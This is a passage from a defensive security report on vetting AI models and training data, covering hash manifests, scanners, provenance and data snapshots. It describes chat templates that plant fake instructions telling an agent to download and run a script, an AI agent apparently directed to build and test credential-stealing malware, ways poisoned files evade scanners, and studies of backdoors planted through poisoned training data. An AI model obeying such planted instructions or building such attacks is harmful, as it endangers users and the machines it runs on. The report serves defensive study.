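| Configuration passed to Hydra | Nothing, in an unpatched library | Any Python function that the configuration names |
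| Safetensors | Python instructions in the weights file, and data after the weights | Danger in the repository's other files |
| GGUF | Python instructions in the weights | Hidden instructions in the template, data after the weights, and bugs in the program that reads it |

All of these can also contain weights that someone trained to misbehave.

### The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). Düzgün found five malicious repositories among these, or about one in 45,000, from two accounts. The five had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. In the title of the post, Düzgün counts these as more than 2,400 victims, but acknowledges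 in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of machines the malware infected is unknown.

An account called Mir2k published two of the models. After the last tensor, both files contained a Windows program that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. At first the chat templates were clean, so the program had no way to start. On 26 November, days after the upload, Mir2k replaced both templates with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would extract the program from the model file and start it.

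Both files would have passed a check of the template at upload, even though they already contained the malware. A team that checked the template then, but let its machines fetch the latest version, would have received the new template without reviewing it. People who downloaded the early version may still have the malware on disk, without the instruction that starts it.

An account called timdedid published the other three. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

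According to Faisal, downloads had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled all five repositories. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still on Ollama, another site for sharing models, with 173 downloads (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). KIberblick recognised the file from its published hash without downloading the model. Companies can also search their own storage for files with that hash, which finds renamed copies too.

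### An AI agent that published malicious models

Two days before Düzgün's scan, the security company JFrog found a Hugging Face account publishing models that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. The first fake model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, combined several of the methods above: Python files that would run for anyone who set `trust_remote_code=True`, two malicious pickles, and a chat template designed to escape its sandbox. PyTorch's default setting blocks the pickles and Transformers blocks the template, but some model servers use Jinja2 without a sandbox and would not block the template.

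Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the machine that had created it, publishing secrets that included an API key, a database password and a task list. JFrog concluded from these that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built and tested the malware. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that contained no weights or pickles. A pickle scanner therefore had nothing to detect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data stolen from a real victim.

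The malware sent what it stole to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would have let this through. Machines that load models should be able to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### How scanners work and how attackers get past them

A model scanner reads a file without loading it. For a pickle, the scanner lists the functions that the file would call and looks for dangerous ones. ReversingLabs explains that Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses, relies on a blacklist, so it misses any dangerous function that isn't listed. Researchers at Checkmarx found such unlisted functions. A list of permitted functions is safer because the scanner rejects anything unfamiliar, although it also rejects some harmless files.

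ReversingLabs found that Picklescan also couldn't properly scan damaged pickle files. These files can still be dangerous because Python follows pickle instructions in order, so a malicious call near the start can run even if the rest of the file is broken. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick, which would exclude the example company's 5 GB quantized model.

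Readers can get a fair idea of how scanners perform on real malware from the two accounts of the November campaigns, heise online's *Hugging Face* on the damaged pickles, and *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). The scan results for the Mir2k files come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

| Malicious file | What the scanners reported | Source |
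|---|---|---|
| Damaged pickles, 2025 | Two scanners found no problem; Picklescan didn't recognise a pickle | heise online |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | "No issue", or still waiting to be scanned after three days online | *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* |
| Fake adapter, May 2026 | Unsafe, but anyone could still download it | Ali |
| Mir2k models, November 2026 | No alert from antivirus or pickle scanners | ThreatRoundup |
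| Model without weights, November 2026 | No warning | ThreatRoundup |

Researchers chose which of these cases to publish, so they don't give a detection rate. They show that a "no issue" result is weak evidence of safety and that a warning on the hub may not prevent a download. Checking the file size would have exposed the fake Qwen2 model, which was 10.2 KB. Even a language model with half a billion parameters takes up about 1 GB at two bytes per weight.

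Chat templates need a different scanner, one that looks for hidden instructions that take effect only when a condition is met. *Canary*, an audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty tried to run code on the machine, and four only changed the model's output. The audit reports no false positives but presents its findings as reasons for review, not verdicts. One of the four output-changing templates was in a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. Such ambiguous cases help explain why another audit counted only five malicious models.

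Reading templates is an unreliable way to find backdoors. The backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, and the added lines looked like ordinary template code. Filters that check users' messages for malicious instructions don't help either, because the template adds its text separately. In 3,868 test runs with AI agents, the poisoned templates got past every such defence the researchers tried.

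Comparing a downloaded template with the original developer's is easier. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories, so most publishers reuse a common one. Nobody needs to read a downloaded template that matches the original exactly, and a reviewer can otherwise concentrate on the lines that differ.

### Why most alarms are false

As with the detector for edited weights, most alarms from scanning a whole hub would be false, even with a far more accurate scanner. Suppose a scanner detects every malicious model and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. Across the 226,310 GGUF repositories, it would flag the five malicious ones and about 226 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 46 would be real. At half an hour per alarm, one person would need nearly three weeks to investigate them all, and by then the attackers could have opened new accounts.

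Existing scanners raise many more alarms than that. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, has examined over four million models and flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. Some of these issues are real dangers and others are just risky practices, so the 1.3% is not a false-alarm rate. There are too many warnings for a hub to have a person study each one.

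A company is in a much easier position because it downloads few models. If it vets 50 a year with the imagined scanner, it can expect one false alarm every 20 years. At a rate of 1.3%, it would see about two flagged models every three years. That is few enough to reject each one and look for another copy, even though most are probably harmless.

A clean scan is less informative. If only about one GGUF repository in 45,000 is malicious, a model picked at random was almost certainly clean before the scan. The risk is much higher for unknown publishers. All five of Düzgün's malicious models came from little-known accounts that advertised "uncensored" or similar versions, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. A company that chose its publishers carefully would have avoided all five without a scanner.

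### Look-alike and reused publisher names

On Hugging Face, a model's address is the publisher's name followed by the model's name, as in `openai/privacy-filter`. Anyone can open an account with a plausible name and copy a well-known model's description. In May 2026, someone did this with OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy had a nearly identical description and a Python file that installed password-stealing malware on Windows.

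According to The Hacker News (2026), the copy became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Researchers found six more repositories with similar code. The attackers probably inflated the copy's numbers, and popularity is easy to fake on other sites too. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in November 2026 in which fake accounts gave each other about 340,000 GitHub stars.

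Attackers also claim names in advance. Mir2k had created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected soon, such as `Qwen4-27B`. Someone searching on the day of a real release could have found Mir2k's repository first.

A correct name can also become dangerous later if the publisher deletes or renames its account and the hub lets someone else take the old name. Any program that still refers to the old address may then download the new owner's files, even though the user's code and settings are unchanged. Hive Security lists this, under the name namespace hijacking, among five ways of attacking model repositories. It resembles buying expired web domains to change a dataset.

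To guard against a model's account passing to a new owner, a company can search its code for model addresses and check that each account still belongs to the expected publisher. Pinning the model by its commit hash makes the download fail if the new owner's repository has a different history. Keeping an internal copy is better still, because programs then don't need to contact the hub.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

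Scanners look for code, suspicious instructions and misplaced data, so they do not find behaviour hidden in a model's weights, such as a backdoor. Fogel and colleagues list evading hub scans as one advantage of training-time poisoning for an attacker.

The detector by Zeng and colleagues catches about 91% of models with one kind of edit and wrongly flags about 10% of clean ones, which makes it more useful to a company than to a hub. If one in a hundred of the models a company considers has such an edit, only about 9% of flagged models would have it, but a clean result would reduce the chance of an edit to about one in a thousand. The test is therefore worth running on a model from a less familiar source.

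A dishonest trainer can also make weights that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization, including in GGUF formats. The company should therefore run its behaviour tests on the quantized file it will use.

### An intake procedure

One person or team should vet each model for the whole company, so that developers don't repeat the work or skip it. The procedure below assumes that nobody has loaded the model yet.

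1. Find the source. Follow a link from the developer's own website or documentation to the model's page, and don't rely on the hub's search. If only a third party offers the needed version, check how long the account has existed, who runs it and whether it explains how it made the files. Write down the exact commit.

2. Check the format. Download the files without loading them, and compare their sizes with what the number of parameters implies. Choose safetensors if the publisher offers it. Look for Python files, pickles, an `auto_map` entry and Hydra's `_target_` entries. If the model needs `trust_remote_code=True`, someone has to read the Python first, and if nobody has time to do that, the company should choose a different model.

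3. Scan the files and compare the chat template with the original developer's. For a GGUF file, also check whether it continues well past the end of the last tensor. Düzgün published a tool for this, gguf-radar, which inspects the template and the extra data without running either. KIberblick recommends reading its code before using it, since it is new, and running it in isolation.

4. Load the model for the first time in a sandbox. Use a disposable machine with updated software, no passwords, no company data and no network connection. Watch for new processes, attempts to connect to the internet and access to files unrelated to the model. Any of these is a reason to reject it. A quiet first load proves less, because some malware, including the program in the Mir2k files, checks for signs of a test machine before it acts.

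5. Convert the model if necessary. A pickle can be loaded in the sandbox with `weights_only=True` and saved as safetensors, which leaves any code behind. For GGUF, the safest choice is to make the file in-house from the developer's original weights. If the company has to use someone else's, gguf-radar can rebuild it without the extra data, and llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option replaces the built-in template with a reviewed one. Conversion doesn't remove a backdoor from the weights.

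6. Keep an internal copy. Store the approved files with their hashes, the original commit and the name of the person who approved them. Let other machines load models only from this store. Treat every update as a new model, including one that changes only the template.

Most of these checks are quick for the example company. Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B as safetensors, Transformers has built-in support for it, and the company makes its own GGUF file, so it doesn't need Python code or a quantized model from an unknown source. If a developer wants to try an uncensored version from an unknown account, vetting will probably take longer, and the company may refuse the request.

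## Checking model files by their hashes

After the company vets the model and approves an internal copy, every other machine can use hashes to confirm that it is about to load exactly those files, so no one has to repeat the vetting.

### Making a manifest

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct needs ten files to run. Four hold the weights, and `model.safetensors.index.json` records which of the four contains each tensor. Two configuration files set the model's dimensions and its default way of choosing words. Three files belong to the tokenizer, and one of these, `tokenizer_config.json`, also contains the chat template. The company lists them all with their hashes in a manifest, which is an ordinary text file:

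1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of every file in the approved folder. On Linux, `sha256sum` does this. Include the licence and the description too, because a rule without exceptions is easier to check.
2. Write one line per file, with its hash and its path inside the folder, and sort the lines by path. Setting `LC_ALL=C` makes Linux sort the same way on every machine, whatever its language.
3. Hash the manifest itself. The resulting 64 characters identify the whole model.
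4. Store the manifest and its hash apart from the model, for example in the source repository that holds the deployment settings, where every change needs a second person's approval. People and programs that can write to the model store should have no write access there.
5. Before each load, build a new manifest from the files on the machine and compare it with the stored one. Refuse to load the model if anything differs, including a missing or an additional file.

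The last step builds a new manifest instead of running `sha256sum --check`, because that command ignores files that aren't on the list.

Fine-tuning and quantization both produce new files, so the company makes a new manifest after each. The final GGUF file contains the configuration, tokenizer and template, so its manifest is very short. If the server also loads an adapter, or a reviewed template through `--chat-template-file`, those files belong in the manifest too.

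Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documents a Python library that builds such manifests. The library uses SHA-256 by default and skips only Git's version-control files. It stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a pointer to a file stored elsewhere, unless the user allows links. That default is useful because Hugging Face's download cache fills its model folders with these links. A homemade script that looks only for ordinary files would find none there and write an empty manifest, and two empty manifests always match. Downloading with the `--local-dir` option puts the files in an ordinary folder, along with a `.cache` folder of download records that the company should delete before hashing.

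### Why not hash the whole folder at once?

Hashing a sorted manifest, which lists each file's name beside its hash, avoids two problems with joining all the files together and hashing the result. First, computers don't all list files in the same order, so two machines with identical files could get different hashes. Second, the joined data doesn't show where one file ends and the next begins, so someone could move the last line of one file to the start of the next without changing the hash. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) also proposes identifying a model folder by the hash of its manifest.

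### Hash trees

A manifest is a simple hash tree, with many hashes at the bottom and one hash above that depends on all of them. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, has more levels. Suppose a program splits a 16 GB model into 16 blocks of 1 GB and hashes each block. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives eight new hashes. Repeating this step gives four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root. A change anywhere in the model changes the root.

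Each step of ordinary SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one, so only one processor core can work on a file at a time. With a hash tree, 16 cores can hash 16 blocks of the file at once. Sigstore's library has a similar option that splits files into 1 GB pieces and lists a hash for each, which makes the manifest longer. The library also supports BLAKE3, a newer hash function that uses a tree internally and so can use several cores without this option.

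A tree also lets a program check part of a file. To check one of the 16 blocks against the root, the program needs that block and four other hashes, one from each level below the root. If one block changes, the program only has to hash that block again and recompute the four hashes above it. This saves a lot of work when fine-tuning leaves most layers unchanged, but none when it changes every weight.

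The root of a hash tree depends on the block size and the hash function, so Sigstore tells users to use the same settings for signing and verification. Users also cannot compare the root directly with the ordinary SHA-256 hash on a model's web page.

### Hashes that hubs and registries already provide

Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories, and each saved version, or commit, has a 40-character hash that depends on every file in it. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that the hub identifies large files by SHA-256 and small ones by SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker would have to prepare both versions in advance, which limits the danger, but the small files usually include the chat template. The company's own SHA-256 manifest removes that weakness.

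To get one exact version, a user adds `--revision` and the full commit hash to the `hf download` command. Otherwise, the command fetches the latest commit on the `main` branch, according to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*.

A branch is a name for whichever commit is newest. In the local cache, `main` is a text file containing a commit hash, and the download tool updates it when it fetches a newer version. Suppose the company vets `main` on Monday and the publisher replaces the chat template on Thursday. A server that starts on Friday will download the new template, while servers that started on Monday keep using the old one. All of them are set to `main`, and none reports an error. Mir2k's malicious templates could have reached users this way. Version labels such as `v1.0` are little better, since the publisher can delete a label and create it again on another commit.

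`hf cache verify` compares downloaded files with the hashes on the hub, and it also accepts a commit hash. If a file doesn't match, the command ends with an error, which a script can use to stop the load. It only warns about missing or extra files unless the user adds `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files`, so an automated check should include both flags.

Ollama checks the SHA-256 hash of each part of a model as it downloads, and names the stored parts after their hashes. A model name such as `llama3.1:8b` can still refer to different files next month. `ollama list` shows the first 12 characters of the model's manifest hash, which is enough to notice an ordinary update, but a determined attacker could produce another manifest with the same 12 characters. The company should record the full hash, which is available through Ollama's local API.

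Container registries use the same method and call the hash a digest. An image's digest is the hash of its manifest, which lists the hash of every layer in the image. The command `docker images --digests` shows the digests of images on a machine. Pulling `gateway@sha256:` followed by the digest always gives the same image or fails, whereas pulling `gateway:latest` gives whatever someone last published under that label. A model packaged as a container image also has a digest, and Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, can now load models packaged this way, as Kliukovkin describes.

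| Identifier | What it covers | Can it later refer to other files? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face branch, such as `main` | The newest commit | Yes, with every commit |
| Hugging Face version label | One commit | Yes, if the publisher recreates it |
| Hugging Face commit hash | Every file in the repository | No, apart from the weakness of SHA-1 |
| SHA-256 of one weight file | That file only | No |
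| Ollama model name or container label | Whatever the publisher last assigned to it | Yes |
| Container digest | The whole image | No |

### How long hashing takes

eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) gives the speed of many hash functions on a 2023 Intel processor. SHA-256 took 2.05 processor cycles per byte. The test machine ran at 1.2 GHz, or 1.2 billion cycles a second, so one core could hash about 585 MB a second. The table also shows the times for a core at 4 GHz, assuming the same number of cycles per byte. Its last row uses the slowest result that Gan and Ghodsi mention for GPT2-XL, 26 seconds for 8.6 GB.

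| Method, on one core | Speed | 16 GB model | 700 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 at 1.2 GHz | 0.59 GB/s | 27 seconds | 20 minutes |
| SHA-256 at 4 GHz | 1.95 GB/s | 8 seconds | 6 minutes |
| BLAKE3 at 4 GHz | 2.33 GB/s | 7 seconds | 5 minutes |
| SHA3-256 at 4 GHz | 0.62 GB/s | 26 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Slowest GPT2-XL result | 0.33 GB/s | 48 seconds | 35 minutes |

These times hold only if the disk can supply data as fast as the processor can hash it. A disk that reads 0.5 GB a second takes 32 seconds to read the smaller model and 23 minutes to read the larger one, whatever the hash function. More cores help only if the storage is fast enough. Eight cores at 4 GHz could hash 700 GB in 45 seconds, but the disk would have to deliver nearly 16 GB a second.

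The example company serves a 5 GB file, which one fast core can hash in under three seconds, so it has little reason to skip the check, even under heavy load. The decision is harder for a company that starts many copies of a 700 GB model to meet a rush of requests, because hashing would delay each copy by several minutes.

Hashing the model while it downloads removes much of that wait. Kliukovkin found that this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass after the download added up to 53%. In the same tests, a 140 GB model took 40.7 minutes to arrive from ordinary cloud storage. That is about 57 MB a second, a tenth of what even the 1.2 GHz core can hash, so hashing easily keeps up with the download. A later pass has to read the whole model back from disk. But hashing during the download does not detect later changes to the stored copy, so a machine that keeps models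 for weeks still needs the slower check.

### Hashing on the graphics processor

Large models usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory. Some systems copy weights from disk straight into that memory, so the main processor never handles them and can't hash them on the way. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to hash the weights once they are in GPU memory.

Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to one of the GPU's many threads. The threads hash their blocks in parallel, and the GPU then combines the results in a Merkle tree. One difficulty is that a model's layers lie scattered across GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three solutions:

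- Copying all the layers into one continuous area works, but it doubles the memory the model needs.
- Hashing each layer separately gives a hash per layer, which can show which layers fine-tuning changed. It is usually the slowest of the three, especially for models with many layers.
- Reading the layers where they lie, with the help of a table of their addresses, was usually the fastest. For GPT2-XL it needed only 54 MB of extra memory, against 8,623 MB for the copying method.

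With the layers left in place, Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, which is slow on ordinary processors. For SHA-256, which those processors have special instructions to compute, Sentry was at most 30 times as fast on the main test GPU. Even a 30-fold speedup would save the example company less than the 8 seconds per load shown in the table above. The speedup matters more for models that take minutes to hash, or for operators who want to check a model repeatedly.

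Sentry can also check datasets. Training programs shuffle their data, which would change an ordinary hash, so Sentry hashes each record and adds up the results in a way that gives the same total in any order. This method, called lattice hashing, also lets a publisher remove a record by subtracting its hash. With small batches of data, the checks took 13% of the data-processing time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset, compared with 41% and 76% on the main processor. However, Sentry can't check the total until it has hashed every record, so a job that trains on records as they arrive will have trained on any altered ones before the check fails, and the company has to discard that work.

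The largest model in these tests, GPT2-XL, has a fifth as many parameters as the example model. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and it hashes only the weights in memory, so the tokenizer, configuration and chat template still need an ordinary manifest.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs present a similar system, designed for Intel GPUs and much larger models. It processes a model in pieces if the whole doesn't fit in GPU memory, and it reuses earlier results for parts that haven't changed. They report that checking a 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes. That is plausible, but the connection to the GPU limits the speed. At the 32 GB a second they give for a current connection, transferring 100 GB takes at least 3 seconds and transferring 700 GB takes about 22, however fast the GPU hashes.

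To show why speed matters, Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 model versions of 50 GB each. But few companies would hash them all on one machine, and 100 servers that each checked the models they run would finish in an hour at most.

The paper's larger aim is to check and run the model inside one protected area of hardware, so that nobody can change the weights in between. This depends on a connection between Intel's protected virtual machines and the GPU that was not yet available when the paper was written. The paper's sample loader reads the file from disk to hash it, then has PyTorch read it from disk again to load it, so someone could still replace the file between the two reads.

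### When a matching hash misleads

A match proves little if the hash comes from the same place as the file, as with the hashes on Positron's page. `hf cache verify` has this limitation because the hub supplies both, and an attacker broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If someone replaces the file and its hash together, the company can detect the change only by comparing the file with a record from somewhere else, such as its own manifest or a copy that another organisation downloaded earlier. If the files at a given commit no longer match the manifest from the day of vetting, the company should stop using that source until someone explains the difference. On the first download, the company has no earlier manifest, so it has to rely on the developer's own hashes or signature.

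A file can also change after it passes the check, so the log shows a match but the model behaves differently from the approved copy. Hashing the file again will reveal the change, unless the attacker has already restored the original. The safest loader reads the file into memory once, then hashes those bytes and loads the model from them. If that isn't practical, the checking program can copy the files to storage that the model server can read but not write to, and hash the copy. llama.cpp normally reads parts of a model from disk as it needs them, so someone who edits the file in place may alter a model that is already running. The `--no-mmap` option makes llama.cpp load the whole file at the start instead.

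Files outside the manifest can also change a model's behaviour, even when every listed file matches its hash. For example, the Transformers library looks for a separate `chat_template.jinja` file and, if it finds one, uses it instead of the template in `tokenizer_config.json`. An attacker who adds that file can give the model new instructions without changing any listed file. A check detects the addition only if it compares everything in the folder with the manifest. IBM, which signs some of its models, tells users to confirm that no files have been added, removed or modified before they verify the signature. Any files the check ignores are also worth reviewing regularly, because it won't detect changes to them.

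If the approved model was bad from the start, its hashes will still match on every machine. The company will learn of the problem only from odd answers, a failed behaviour test or a warning from researchers. If the warning includes the hash of a malicious file, the company can search its manifests to find every server that loaded it.

To show who approved the list, the company can also sign the manifest, using the format from the industry group OpenSSF.

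### When the hashes don't match

A hash mismatch can also have a harmless cause, but the server should still refuse the model. The names and sizes of the affected files often show where to look first.

| What the comparison shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A weight file is only about 130 bytes long | Git fetched the short text that stands in for a large file | Run `git lfs pull` and hash again |
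| A weight file is shorter than expected | The download stopped early | Download the file again |
| Only text files differ, and only on Windows | Git changed the line endings | Download with `hf download` instead |
| There are additional files in `.cache` | The download tool saved its own records | Delete that folder and hash again |
| Several files differ after a restart | The server fetched `main` and got a newer commit | Pin the approved commit, and vet the new one separately |
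| A file differs but has the expected size | A faulty disk, a new version or tampering | Keep the file as evidence, restore the internal copy and investigate |

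## Keeping training data intact and traceable

Manifests work for datasets as well as for models, but data needs more record-keeping. The example company's support records change every day, and several programs clean, filter and reformat them before training starts. If a fine-tuned model produces bad output, the company needs to know which records it was trained on, where each one came from and how the programs changed it.

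### From live records to a signed snapshot

1. Take a snapshot. Export the 50,000 records from the live database to storage that nobody can write to afterwards, and give each record a permanent number. Train only from this copy.
2. Hash each record. The list of hashes takes up less than 4 MB. The export script should always write a record's fields in the same order, because a different order changes the hash. For a dataset of billions of documents, hash blocks of about 1 GB instead, in a hash tree if parts of it will change. A block's hash shows that something in the block changed, but not which document.
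3. Keep the source and licence with each part. For a support record, this means the customer account, the date and the terms under which the company may use the text. For a public dataset, it means the address, the exact version and the licence.
4. Sign the manifest, which lists the record numbers, hashes, sources and licences. The manifest's own hash then identifies the dataset, for instance in a bill of materials.
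5. Log every transformation. For each step, such as removing duplicates or names, record the script's commit hash, its settings, any random seed, the manifests of the input and output, and the number of records in each.
6. Reprocess from the snapshot. If a cleaning rule changes or someone finds a bad record, correct the rule and run all the steps again. Nobody should edit the cleaned copy by hand.

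Record counts can expose tampering before anyone compares hashes. If 50,000 records go into a step that removes 1,300 duplicates, 48,700 should come out. An output of 48,950 means that 250 records came from somewhere else.

Repeating the steps also tests whether the log is complete. If the same snapshot and scripts produce different hashes, the log is missing something, often a random seed or a software version. A language model that rewrites records may produce different text each time, so the company should keep the rewritten records as a new snapshot.

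The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a similar system. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and each lasting change is added to a log that nobody can rewrite. The training job checks the database's certificate when it opens the data. If the check fails, the company should stop training and audit the whole database.

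Under the guidance, companies can delete old data when they have to. If a customer has a right to deletion, the company can make a new snapshot without that customer's records and log the reason. The company should also keep the manifest private, since someone could identify a very short record, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible value.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

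Publishers distribute many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, to avoid storage costs and problems with privacy and copyright. Users download the images themselves. The images at those addresses can change while the list stays the same, so a user may train on images that no reviewer saw.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how easily an attacker could tamper with a dataset by buying expired domains that had hosted its images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a simulated attack on that dataset, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. New datasets are also vulnerable, because collecting the image addresses takes long enough for some domains to expire. When COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of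 its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten lists and monitored the requests those domains received. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

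Wikipedia has a related weakness. It publishes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule, and many datasets use them. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if editors soon undo it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would reduce that. They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. On English Wikipedia, editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

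Publishers of datasets distributed as lists of image addresses can include a hash of each image, so that the download program can discard any image that has changed. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and img2dataset, the most popular download program, gained an option to check them. However, three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Hashes also help only if the download program checks them, and most download scripts for two older face datasets did not.

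Strict checking also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design images to fool it. A company that is legally allowed to store the images should therefore save its own copy on the day of the review.

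### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to plant a fixed share of the data. This made large models seem safer, because even 0.1% of their training text is a huge amount to plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by random text. The goal was a model that wrote normally but produced gibberish after the trigger.

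One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model in this report's example, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Whether the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

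Anthropic notes that the pattern in these results may not hold for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish, which is easy to teach. In a test with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study did not test whether a backdoor from the original training survives post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant.

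Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that poisoned pretraining data can plant a backdoor in an agent. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command.

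| Study | Largest model | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Result in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | Rare string | 250 | Reliable gibberish, before any post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | Rare string | 2,500 | Attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | Rare string | About 500,000 | Attacker's command on 10.5% of prompts |
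| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | Ordinary-looking file path | About 500,000 | Attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts |

The dangerous behaviour therefore needed far more poisoned data than the gibberish. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents gave only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. But the attack's success rate rose with model size in every set-up, and the largest models that companies use are hundreds of times larger than the ones tested.

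An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text in public web comments would get through. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, 71.9% of comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Together these rates give 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents. An automated program could do this, especially since most of those pages would have nowhere to post. The researchers simulated the comments rather than posting them.

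Graf and colleagues also planted text that favoured one company over its competitor. Post-training removed most of this bias, especially in larger models, which is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. This may be because ordinary post-training affects a model's general preferences but never includes the backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't correct the hidden behaviour.

### What a review of the data can miss

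As with models, matching hashes show that the data has not changed since the review, but not that the reviewers caught everything.

Suppose 250 of the 50,000 support records are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 500 records chosen at random has about an 8% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones, and a reviewer who reads 100 has about a 60% chance. Even a reviewer who sees one may not recognise it, because it can look like an ordinary customer message.

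Automatic filters have the same difficulty. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several, including a language model acting as a judge, on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most set-ups found none of the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) gave some of its filters the exact method and target of the attack and concluded that poisoning can survive even such defences.

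Filters have done better on datasets of images and captions. *TraceGuard* (2026) looks for patterns that many poisoned examples share, and suppressed a range of attacks across 19 set-ups. But it also removes some harmless data, and attackers who know how it works may be able to evade it.

The source records in the manifest also let the company limit how many records it takes from any one customer. This helps because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. With a limit of 20, an attacker would need 13 accounts to plant 250 records. That won't stop a determined attacker, but a group of new accounts sending similar messages is easier to notice. If the company later finds a malicious account, it can remove all of that account's records, reprocess the snapshot and fine-tune again. Retraining is much more expensive for a developer who finds poison in a base model's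 data.

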